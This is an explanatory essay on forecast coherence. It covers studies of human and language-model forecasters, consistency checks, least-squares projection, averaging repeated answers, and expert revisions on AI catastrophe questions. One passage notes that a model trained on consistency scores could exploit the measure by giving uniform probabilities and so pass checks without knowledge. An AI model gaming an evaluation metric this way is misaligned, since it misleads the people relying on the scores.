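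Election forecasts also contain a partisan bias that coherence checks cannot detect. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, which analysed a survey of more than 19,000 people, found that partisans gave their favoured candidates higher probabilities. A supporter who gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning a state and a 10% chance of losing it is still coherent. The biases balanced out across the group, whose predictions beat both the prediction market Intrade and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* found, using the half-million estimates, that compensating for psychological bias during the adjustment improved accuracy further.

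In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), participants estimated some probabilities directly and, for others, judged how many times more likely one event was than another. Adjusting the estimates to make them coherent always improved accuracy. The benefit of giving more weight to more coherent participants depended on the weighting formula and on how the questions were asked, and it was smaller for questions unrelated to those used to set the weights.

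### Why coherent answers might be better ones

Collins and colleagues point out that correct answers are always coherent. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "one of the two", without thinking about probability theory. Someone who is unsure has to make the third number equal the sum of the first two, and often fails. Researchers can therefore use coherence to find the people who probably know the answer, even when they don't know it themselves.

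If this explanation is right, weighting should work better when coherence is hard to fake, and it did. In one of the two experiments, the students judged the related statements one after another, so a student who understood the rules could give coherent estimates without knowing anything about the moon landing. In the other, they went through all 60 topics before returning to the next statement about Armstrong and Aldrin. Few would remember their earlier numbers by then, so those who were still coherent were more likely to know the answer. Weighting beat equal weights in more than 82% of the simulations with the separated statements, even in groups of two. With the statements together, the figure could be as low as 59%.

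Weighting can also reduce the influence of uninformative answers. Many people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, which Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". Someone who gives 50% to a statement and 50% to its negation is coherent, so researchers who checked only that pair would count a lack of knowledge as a sign of expertise. Asking about three related statements can reveal the problem. If the same person gives 50% to Armstrong, 50% to Aldrin and 50% to "one of the two", the first two answers imply 100% for the third. Projection changes the three answers to 33%, 33% and 67%, and the person gets less weight because their answers changed so much. According to Collins and colleagues, weighting in the 2013 experiments worked better without the check on negations.

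Coherence weighting does not filter out all 50% answers. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people answered questions about a fictional island with two species of turtle. Four of these people answered 50% to every question, and their answers happened to be coherent. Under the harshest weighting, groups of 100 were less accurate than groups of 25 because they occasionally included one of these four people.

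The turtle experiments produced the largest gain from weighting, up to 38%, but they are a poor guide to forecasting because participants received some of the probabilities and had to calculate others from them. In the general-knowledge task, by contrast, coherence was only a sign that someone knew the answer. Suppose 40% of the turtles belong to the first species, and 75% of the first species and 25% of the second carry a certain gene. Then the share of all turtles with the gene must be 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 25% = 45%. Anyone who accepts the given figures and gives a different answer is incoherent, and wrong for the same reason.

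### Are coherent people more accurate in general?

Coherence might also be a sign of care, since people who work to make their estimates consistent may work just as hard to get the facts right. If so, researchers could identify good forecasters by their coherence on any convenient set of questions.

Early research gives little support to the idea that making estimates coherent improves their accuracy. Collins and colleagues cite studies by Wright and Ayton (1987) and Wright and colleagues (1988, 1994), which found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy across several tasks and levels of expertise. In the 1994 study, Wright and colleagues concluded that differences in people's coherence might not predict differences in their accuracy.

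Collins and colleagues reply that these experiments had too few participants to detect a moderate correlation. They also object to the way the studies measured coherence, which could easily hide a real relationship between coherence and accuracy. The accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions added up, but the coherence score averaged the violations, so opposite ones cancelled. Someone whose probabilities add up to 130% on one question and 70% on the next would have an average violation of zero and count as perfectly coherent.

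Later studies did find correlations between coherence and accuracy, including one on forecasts of the 2011 baseball championship. Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters were more coherent than other forecasters. But this difference between groups doesn't show how well coherence could be used to pick the better of two experts. Superforecasters may be coherent because they have practiced a lot with probabilities, and accurate partly for other reasons, such as following the news closely.

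Collins and colleagues ran the most direct test of general carefulness. They weighted each student's answer on one topic by that student's coherence on the other 59. This barely improved accuracy when the related statements had appeared together, and produced small, uneven gains when they had been far apart. Coherence on other questions was more useful in the turtle task, where the same skill in calculation helped with every answer.

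I find the replies to the early studies persuasive as criticism, but they don't show that coherent people are better forecasters in general. The coherence of someone's answers on a question seems to be evidence of how much they know about that question, but only weak evidence of anything else. If an AI researcher answered card and dice problems coherently, that would be a weak reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk.

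### What AI catastrophe questions lack

Weighting by coherence worked on the general-knowledge task because some of the students knew the answers. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so weighting can't identify people who do. It would still favor anyone who is coherent and certain. A researcher who gives extinction 0% and survival 100% would get full weight, and so would one who gives them 100% and 0%. Students who were that certain were usually right, but we have no comparable reason to expect that people who are certain about AI are right.

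The question included every figure that the analysts and the turtle participants needed, so reasoning coherently from those figures led to the correct answer. AI experts have no agreed base rate to start from, and an expert who starts with a bad guess will reach another bad guess even by reasoning coherently.

The probabilities in the tribe task were also fairly large, from 8% to 46%. Lowering four inflated answers by 16 points each was almost certain to improve accuracy on average, but a correction of that size would be far larger than an estimate of 0.3%.

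In most of these experiments, nobody could dispute the rules, such as that the detainee belonged to exactly one of four tribes. Researchers sometimes impose consistency with a theory of behaviour instead, and no theorem guarantees that this improves accuracy. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They also asked how likely she was to succeed if she did, and what chance of success she would require before acting.

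Under the strictest rule that Gomez and colleagues considered, a person deciding whether to call an election does so only if her chance of success exceeds the chance she requires. A forecaster who put her chance at 50% and her requirement at 55% would therefore be assigned a forecast of 0%. If the forecaster's direct forecast had been 60% and she had called the election, the rule would have worsened their Brier score from 0.16 to 1. Expecting rapid AI progress but little danger breaks no rule of probability, although an expert who does so may seem inconsistent in the same way because the combination conflicts with a theory about AI.

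The stock and economic forecasts are the closest match to questions about AI, because nobody knew the answers and the forecasters had to judge the base rates themselves. Making each person's forecasts coherent lowered the Brier score by 12% for stocks and 9% for the economy. But those forecasts covered a single quarter, and only some of the events happened, so the researchers could measure whether the adjustment had made the estimates more accurate.

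## What happens when language models' forecasts are made consistent?

Accuracy sometimes improves, but most of the improvement seems to come from better use of evidence rather than consistency. In the most complete experiment so far, least-squares projection improved a model's Brier score by 2.8%, and a trained model that also received the reasoning behind the forecasts improved it by 9.3%. Another method made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4.0% less accurate.

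Researchers can test the effect of consistency more cleanly on language models than on human experts, who would tire over thousands of related questions and remember their earlier answers. A model can answer each question in a separate chat, with no memory of the others. Researchers can then correct the same forecasts in several ways and score every version on the same outcomes.

Much of the inconsistency comes from asking related questions in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave three models sets of related questions from ForecastBench. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the probability rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30. Access to the earlier answers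 is apparently enough to make the later ones consistent with them, though it adds no knowledge of the events.

### Enforcing one rule at a time

Much of the later work builds on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues. They collected questions from forecasting sites and news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. A language model then turned these into groups of questions, each linked by one of ten rules. One group might contain A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". Another might contain A, "B if A happens" and "A and B".

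Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency partly by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, the expert who gave 12% to an AI-caused catastrophe gave only 8% to a catastrophe from any cause. A trader could buy a contract from the expert for 8 cents that pays $1 after any catastrophe, and sell the expert one for 12 cents that pays $1 after an AI-caused catastrophe. The trader would gain at least 4 cents whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit with a market formula that also gives the same gap more weight near 0% and 100%. They count a violation when the profit reaches roughly what a trader could make from someone who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, reached that threshold on more than half of the complement pairs.

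They then tried to enforce consistency on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For each question, their program generated related questions, obtained forecasts for them, and adjusted all the forecasts to make them coherent. For example, if the model gave a question 50% and a paraphrase of it 70%, both would become about 60%. The program kept only the corrected forecast for the original question, and could repeat the process. Without correction, the model's Brier score was 0.185 (lower is better).

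| Rule enforced | Brier score after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement sum to 100% | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Both of these | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Conditional forecasts average to the total | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Four rounds of the complement rule removed almost 90% of the complement violations but made the forecasts 9% less accurate. They also made other inconsistencies worse, raising the share of failed "A and B" checks from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues concluded that enforcing consistency did not reliably improve accuracy.

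This result is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, which covers the total score of an event and its complement, because the experiment scored only the original question. If a model handles negative wording badly, the correction adds that error to the original forecast and makes it worse. There is some evidence that a stronger model, GPT-5.1, has this weakness. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, it had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their complements, although a coherent forecaster would get the same score on both.

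The two rules that helped may have done so by adding information. Paraphrasing a question produces a second answer to it, and averaging the two removes some random error. The conditional rule brings in a related event that might affect the outcome.

### Several ways to correct the same forecasts

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger comparison with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. The model could search the web, but only for sources published before each question was released. The test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 built from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. Each group counted for half of the score.

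Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the related questions. For each original question, it wrote the complement, a chain of narrower and broader events, and, when it could produce a sensible one, a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen. The average group contained about seven questions, including the original, and GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately.

The raw forecasts were very inconsistent. The sum of the probabilities for an event and its complement typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. For a full set of alternatives, the difference was typically about 47 points. Both figures are root-mean-square averages, which give large differences extra weight.

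The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to correct these forecasts. For each group of questions, it received all the questions along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning. They rewarded it about equally for matching known outcomes, obeying the probability rules, and staying close to GPT-5.1's numbers. The outcomes came from ForecastBench questions released between March 2025 and February 2026, before the test questions.

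The table compares this method with the alternatives. The complement error is the squared gap between 100% and the sum of the forecasts for an event and its complement. Negative changes are improvements in both columns.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in complement error |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to obey the rules, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |
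| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs on each question | −6.6% | −76% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −85% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the reasoning | −5.8% | −22% |
| Trained model with the reasoning | −9.3% | −89% |

The two methods that removed all the inconsistency were among the least accurate. One was less accurate than the raw forecasts, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

The untrained GPT-5.1 may have done poorly because of its prompt. The model had to reassess every probability and treat the initial numbers only as estimates, without seeing the evidence from the web searches. It may therefore have replaced researched forecasts with less informed ones. A human expert could do the same when a researcher sends back a list of contradictory numbers months after the expert studied the question.

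Projection improved accuracy, which was not guaranteed because the experiment again scored only the original question in each group. The gain was less than half of that from running GPT-5.1 ten times and averaging the forecasts, a method that uses no probability rules.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

The reasoning made the largest difference. It more than tripled the trained model's gain, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). Without the reasoning, the trained model did about as well as projection, even though it had learned from a year of outcomes. The untrained GPT-5.1 also improved the forecasts when it had the reasoning.

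In principle, the reasoning behind two inconsistent forecasts can show which one to adjust more. In the example of two victory margins, projection uses only the numbers, so it has to split the difference between 40% and 50%. If the reasoning shows that one forecast is based on recent polls and the other on a general impression of the economy, there are grounds for moving the second one further.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their method without rewarding the model for consistency during training. The Brier score improved by 9.7% instead of 9.3%, a difference that chance easily explains. The forecasts were less consistent, with complement error falling by 52% instead of 89%. The reward therefore made the forecasts more consistent but not detectably more accurate.

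In another version, the trained model received ten runs of the same question instead of a group of related ones. The improvement was 8.9%, again statistically indistinguishable from the full method's. So the related questions, which make a consistency check possible, weren't necessary for most of the accuracy gain. They mainly helped the model produce consistent forecasts.

Yuan and colleagues write that all three ingredients (related questions, a reward for consistency, and the reasoning) are necessary for their gains in accuracy and consistency together. That is a fair reading of the results for both goals combined, but only the reasoning has clear support for improving accuracy alone.

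It is unclear how much of the gain came from combining the reasoning from several runs. The experiment never tested the trained model with the reasoning from just one run, so part of the gain could have come from a second model judging the evidence better. Training on outcomes may also have helped, since the trained model gained 9.3% and the untrained GPT-5.1 gained 5.8% with the same material. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), as could the trained model's lead over the average of ten runs (p = 0.21).

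Training a model on outcomes can make its forecasts more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged probabilities, not for consistency. Its forecasts for events up to 2028 still became more consistent, by 44% on the trader's-profit measure according to the paper's main text. This suggests that consistency can be a by-product of better forecasting, which would explain why accuracy and consistency often go together even though forcing consistency adds little accuracy.

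### Can consistency serve as a score before the outcome is known?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency can be used as a proxy for accuracy by comparing the consistency of different models and prompts with their later Brier scores. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.62 for the trader's-profit measure and 0.85 for a second measure, which allows for random variation in the forecasts. On questions from news articles, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.66.

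Some rules were much more informative about accuracy than others. Using the profit measure, violations of the rule linking A, "B if A" and "A and B" had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with forecasting error on the two sets of questions. For the complement rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models with more complement violations tended to be more accurate. Because there were ten rules and at most 15 forecasters to compare, the highest correlations are probably partly due to luck.

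Part of the relationship also reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The profit measure was therefore only slightly better at predicting accuracy than an exam with no forecasting in it, although the second measure was considerably better.

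Comparing answers from the same model avoids this problem. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, from which a researcher could calculate the exact probability of an event. Each model estimated that probability directly. In separate chats, it also estimated the probabilities needed to calculate it with the law of total probability. For every model, items with larger gaps between the direct and calculated estimates tended to have larger errors in the direct estimate, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62.

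Some of the correlation is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, but the less accurate answer differed between models. When the gap was large, the direct answers had the larger average error for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the calculated answers did for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5. Always trusting one type of answer would therefore help with some models and hurt with others. Like the turtle experiments, these items test reasoning from supplied information, so the correlations may be weaker for real forecasts.

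Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's more often kept the same sign. Averaging repeated answers should remove much of the instability but little of the lasting contradiction. The best models had little of either, and GPT-6.1 Sol's two results differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

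That is a problem for using consistency as a score, since it can't distinguish between forecasters who all pass. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes such checks for evaluating and training models, but only as a complement to other measures. FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting agents, found that its more consistent agents were also more accurate. But it says the measure relies on the individual forecasts being reasonable, because an agent that answered 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent and useless.

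The agent in that example would fail a check on a question with three alternatives. But a forecaster who gave each alternative one third and calculated everything else from those numbers would pass every check without knowing anything about the subject. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to score well on consistency could learn to exploit the measure in such ways.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that common methods of improving calibration left violations of the probability rules unchanged. Differences in coherence can also exaggerate differences in skill. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that models varied more in coherence than in accuracy, and that coherence depended strongly on how the researchers obtained the forecasts. Comparing the coherence of forecasters who saw their earlier answers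 with that of forecasters who didn't would therefore be a poor way to tell who knew more.

Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 consistency checks for questions that resolve by or in 2028. Researchers can already use them to see which models contradict themselves on these longer-range questions. It is unknown whether the more consistent models are also more accurate that far ahead, because the correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions that resolved within a few months in 2024.

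### What carries over to human experts

The mathematics of projection is the same whoever made the forecasts, but the size of the gain may differ. Projection improved individual people's forecasts by 9% to 19% in the five panels that Predd and colleagues studied, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.1. But Predd and colleagues' scores included compound events, such as "A and B", where people make many of their mistakes. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions, so the two results don't show that people benefit more.

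Reasoning would probably help when correcting experts' estimates too. A researcher who finds a contradiction can ask the expert for the reasons behind each estimate, then change the one with weaker support. But a survey of a thousand people rarely collects detailed reasons along with the probabilities. Human explanations may also be less useful than GPT-5.1's, which listed arguments for and against each event and drew on a fresh web search.

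Other parts of the method have no good human equivalent. Nobody can ask an expert the same question ten times and have them forget their previous answers. The trained model also learned from hundreds of resolved questions, and there are no resolved cases of AI catastrophe. Researchers could train a similar model on AI capability milestones, many of which resolve, but they would have to assume that what it learned also applies to catastrophes.

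The forecasts also cover short horizons. Yuan and colleagues used questions released between May and July 2026 and scored them the same year, so the outcomes were only months away. A web search can find strong evidence about an event that close. For an event in 2100, combining several forecasters' reasoning may only combine the same few speculative arguments.

An average Brier score also gives little weight to skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the score favours a forecaster who is good at questions with probabilities near 50% but has no skill with rare events. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.3% and a forecaster says 3%. This tenfold error adds only about 0.0007 to the expected Brier score on that question, a twentieth of the average improvement that the trained model achieved. A method could therefore achieve a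 much better average score than the alternatives and still overstate small risks tenfold.

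## Does asking the same expert again improve the estimate?

Usually it does, but only a little, and only if the researcher averages the two answers. Averaging with a second expert's answer helps more, because one person tends to make the same mistakes twice. There is much less evidence on whether experts improve their estimates when a researcher points out a contradiction. (Revising after seeing a panel's answers, as in a Delphi study, is a separate matter.)

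Averaging an expert's repeated answers is the simplest case of least-squares projection. The average can score worse than the first answer, so how much averaging helps depends on how much new information the second answer adds.

### Why a second answer can help

Averaging two estimates from the same expert removes some of the random variation between them. An expert might say 8% on Monday and 12% on Friday because different examples came to mind. But part of an expert's error is systematic, and averaging doesn't remove that part. Someone who overrates the speed of AI progress will probably do so both times.

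If both answers have the same mean squared error (MSE), and r is the correlation between their errors, then

MSE of the average = MSE × (1 + r) / 2.

This version assumes that the errors average zero over many questions. Suppose an expert's answers typically miss the right figure by 10 percentage points, an MSE of 0.01. If the errors of the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the average of the two has an MSE of 0.009 and typically misses by 9.5 points. If the expert's first answer is instead averaged with that of an equally accurate colleague, and the two experts' errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the typical miss falls to 7.7 points.

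Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people the same general-knowledge questions twice. Averaging in a person's immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in someone else's guess. When the second guess came three weeks later, it helped about a third as much as someone else's.

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), by van Dolder and van den Assem, is a much larger test. It uses about 1.2 million guesses from three competitions in which visitors to Dutch casinos estimated the number of objects in a champagne glass for a prize of €100,000. The average of a player's first two guesses had a mean squared error 14% to 21% lower than that of the first guess alone, depending on the year. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so guessing twice the true number was as bad as guessing half. Some of the gain came from learning,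 since second guesses were better than first ones.

To compare one person with a crowd, van Dolder and van den Assem divide each error into a bias that all players share, a bias peculiar to the player, and random variation. Averaging one player's guesses reduces only the random variation, while averaging different players' guesses also reduces their personal biases. If the random variation has variance σ² and the personal biases have variance τ², the average of unlimited guesses from one player is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² players. In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ², so that number is about one and a half. By the same reasoning, adding a second guess from the same player improves accuracy by about a third as much as adding a guess from another player.

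Neither kind of averaging reduces the shared bias, which can be large. In the 2015 competition, the geometric mean of all the guesses was 86% too high. AI experts who rely on the same few arguments may also share a bias, and asking each of them again would not reveal it.

Waiting before asking again seems to help. The correlation between a casino player's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when they were simultaneous to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Putting those correlations into the formula gives gains of 10% and 25%. Van Dolder and van den Assem report somewhat higher gains, 16–18% and about 30%, because they averaged the percentage gains of individual players. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) write that the effect of delay has replicated, but van Dolder and van den Assem cite a pre-registered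 replication that did not find it.

The type of average matters when errors are proportional to the size of the number. In the casino data, the arithmetic mean of all the guesses was at least 346% too high every year, far worse than the geometric mean. If an expert puts the probability of extinction at 2% in one survey and 10% in the next, the arithmetic average is 6% and the geometric average is 4.5%. The arithmetic average has the Brier guarantee, but the geometric average may suit an expert whose small probabilities vary several-fold from one day to the next.

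### Telling people to doubt their first answer

A researcher who can't wait several weeks might get a more independent second answer by asking the expert to think about the question differently. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half of them later simply dated the events again. The others saw their first answers and had to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether each date was too early or too late, and guess again.

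| Averaged with the first answer | Reduction in error | Cases where the true date lay between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same person's repeated answer | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person's answer after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's answer | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The last column explains much of the difference. If the true date is 1800 and the first guess is 1810, averaging in any second guess between 1770 and 1810 reduces the error. A second guess of 1775 is off by 25 years, compared with 10 for the first, but it errs in the opposite direction, so the average of 1792.5 is off by only 7.5 years.

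By this measure, a person's reconsidered answer was worth a little over half as much as another person's answer. However, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* reanalysed the data and found that the advantage of the special instructions disappeared under measures that did not depend on how often people exactly repeated their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain across the 40 questions. A student who repeated more than half of the dates would have a median gain of zero, however much the other answers improved. The reanalysis suggests that people may partly know when they can't improve on their first answer, and then change it only if instructed to.

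Both sides accept that averaging one person's estimates helps, but they disagree about the instructions. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight publications, including their own, that found a gain from averaging.

One step in those instructions, deciding whether the first answer was too high or too low, can make averaging less likely to improve the estimate. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people. In the first five, participants predicted other people's preferences or the results of basketball games, then had to give a second, different answer. Half of them had to decide whether their first answer was too high or too low before giving the second. The average of the two guesses beat the first guess in 47% to 55% of cases without that question, depending on the study, and in 46% to 50% with it. The average did worse with the question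 in all five studies, although chance could explain the difference in two of them.

Asking people to choose a direction seems to change which way they move their second guesses. Without that question, most participants moved back towards the middle of the scale, which helped because about three-quarters of first guesses had been too extreme. Participants who had to choose a direction more often moved further from the middle. When the correct answer was extreme, choosing a direction increased the gain from averaging the two guesses.

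This makes the method risky for AI catastrophe estimates. An expert who first says 2% and then drifts towards the middle of the scale will give a higher number the second time, whether or not the first was too low. If the true risk is far below 2%, the average of the two answers will be worse than the first. The experiments don't show how to tell whether the first answer was too low when the correct answer is unknown.

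### Asking the expert to resolve a contradiction

A contradiction gives an expert a specific reason to reconsider. The expert in the opening questionnaire directly estimated a 12% risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, but their answers about rapid and slower progress implied 5.2%. They could resolve the contradiction just by lowering the 12% to 5.2%. Keeping the 12% would require a much less comfortable change, such as raising the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 27%. An expert in a hurry will probably lower the 12%, but that is no evidence that 5.2% is the better estimate.

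Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who observed that when our opinions conflict, "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones", but complained that no theory made the difference between sure and unsure precise. They propose measuring how sure the expert is by asking for an upper and lower limit for each probability. The wider the range, the further the calculation may move that number.

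In their example, a person puts the chance of a major energy crisis in the next decade at 70%. The person also puts it at 50% if some other event happens first, such as a breakthrough in solar power, and at 80% if it doesn't. That other event is known to have a 50% chance, so the conditional answers imply 65%. If the person is equally unsure of all three answers and the errors in them are independent, the 65% has half the error variance of the 70%, because it averages two judgements. It therefore gets twice the weight, and the reconciled estimate is 67%.

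For the AI expert, the method gives about 7.5% if all four answers, including the 40% chance of rapid progress, are equally uncertain. It gives about 6% if the expert's range for the 12% is twice as wide as the others. In both cases, the method uses more of what the expert knows than taking the midpoint would, provided that the ranges reflect the expert's actual uncertainty. An expert who is overconfident about a number will also give it too narrow a range.

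The method can easily exaggerate how much the expert has learned. In the energy example, reconciliation triples the precision of the estimate (one divided by the error variance) if the errors in the expert's answers are uncorrelated. But one person's answers probably share errors, and if the correlations between them are all 0.5, precision rises by only half. The reconciled estimate is 67% in both cases, so readers can't tell from it that the precision is lower.

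Lindley and colleagues also consider simply telling people to resolve their inconsistencies as they see fit. They think this would often work, but they prefer an explicit model because it shows what information is needed to resolve the inconsistencies. Their paper presents a method and worked examples but doesn't test whether people's revised numbers are more accurate.

Some experiments come close to such a test. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel describe a 1988 study by Lindeman and colleagues in which people repeatedly judged from a description whether a person was an engineer or a lawyer. Feedback moved their probabilities closer to the correct values, though Esponda and colleagues call this type of feedback highly unnatural. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, memory aids improved people's estimates of the chance that several events would all happen. Mandel (2015),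 in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested brief training in how to organise the information in a problem.

These experiments show that people can learn to follow the rules better with help. But the help was feedback, a memory aid or a lesson, which is different from showing experts two of their own conflicting numbers and letting them choose which to change. The experiments don't show whether experts in that position would reconsider the evidence or just change whichever number is easiest to change. The closest evidence comes from language models. When GPT-5.1 had to make forecasts consistent, it made them less accurate without the original reasoning and more accurate with it.

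To learn whether experts revise contradictory estimates because they have reconsidered the evidence or because they want to finish the questionnaire, a researcher could ask for a range and reasons for each estimate before revealing the contradiction. Experts who reconsider the evidence should mostly change the numbers they were least sure of and be able to say what they had overlooked, while those who want to finish should mostly change whichever number requires the fewest other changes. On questions that resolve soon, the researcher could also compare the accuracy of the revised estimates with that of the average from a second group, who answer again without hearing about any contradiction.

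### Revising as evidence arrives

Both of an expert's answers deserve weight if no new evidence has appeared between them. When important news has arrived in the meantime, averaging the answers partly undoes the expert's response to it.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 forecasters revised their estimates in a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions. The forecasters worked alone and could update whenever they liked. The researchers used each person's updating habits on half of the questions to predict that person's accuracy on the other half.

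Forecasters who made frequent, small updates were the most accurate. On the tournament's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, a typical untrained forecaster scored 0.36. The predicted score was 0.33 for someone whose updates were typically 10 percentage points instead of the usual 20, and 0.39 for someone whose updates were typically 31 points. The number of forecasts per question made a similar difference.

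People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success is not a reason for experts to hold back when they revise. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%, so people had been slightly too cautious. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started out no better than others but finished with more accurate forecasts.

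Some of this skill can be taught. A randomly assigned one-hour course improved accuracy by 8–10% and made updates 12% smaller on average. The course covered base rates and combining sources as well as updating, so the experiment doesn't show that smaller updates caused the improvement.

Forecasters who often re-entered their previous forecast were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did. If an expert answers 5% in two consecutive surveys, the repetition is not evidence that 5% is right.

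The typical question in the tournament closed after about three months, and most news changed the odds only gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common. A single AI system with unexpected abilities might justify a large revision, and making only small revisions would then suggest inattention.

### The same question after nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which also produced the catastrophe forecasts quoted earlier, can be used to study how AI experts revise their forecasts. The panel is meant to track, through monthly surveys, what experts and the public believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members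 of the public.

In the summer of 2025, the panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each person spread their probability across the levels, so each forecast has an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's second set of answers, given in April and May 2026.

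| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. Even one level is a large difference, equivalent to the gap between credit cards and electricity. About 40 people (15%) raised their forecasts by more than a level, and about 29 (11%) lowered theirs by more than a level. The group's average changed little because these large individual changes nearly cancelled out.

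The upward shift doesn't show that the 2025 forecasts were irrational, even if its direction was predictable. Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a rational forecast only has to equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by their probability. That average can combine a likely small change in one direction with an unlikely large change in the other. For example, someone might give an event a 10% chance of happening this year, including a 1% chance of happening this month. If the month passes without the event, the forecast should fall to about 9.1%. The forecaster can expect this decrease because it is 99% likely, but the 1% chance of a rise to 100% balances it.

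The changes also don't show how much of the revision was a response to evidence. Everyone on the panel lived through the same nine months of AI progress, yet some became much more impressed and others much less. They may have interpreted the news differently, or their answers may vary from day to day even without news. To find out which, the institute could ask some panellists the same question again after a few weeks with little news. If their answers moved almost as much as they did over nine months, most of the individual changes would be random variation, and averaging each person's 2025 and 2026 answers would probably improve the estimates. If the answers barely moved, the 2026 forecasts should replace the older ones.

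The gap between experts and superforecasters also narrowed, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The institute had published the first results in the meantime, so some panellists may have known the others' views before answering again.

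## Do Delphi rounds improve accuracy or only agreement?

Delphi rounds usually improve accuracy a little and agreement much more. In 16 studies, Delphi panels beat a plain average of separate estimates 12 times and lost twice. But panellists move towards the panel's median far more strongly than towards the right answer, so the narrow range of final answers can make a panel look better informed than it is.

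### How the method works

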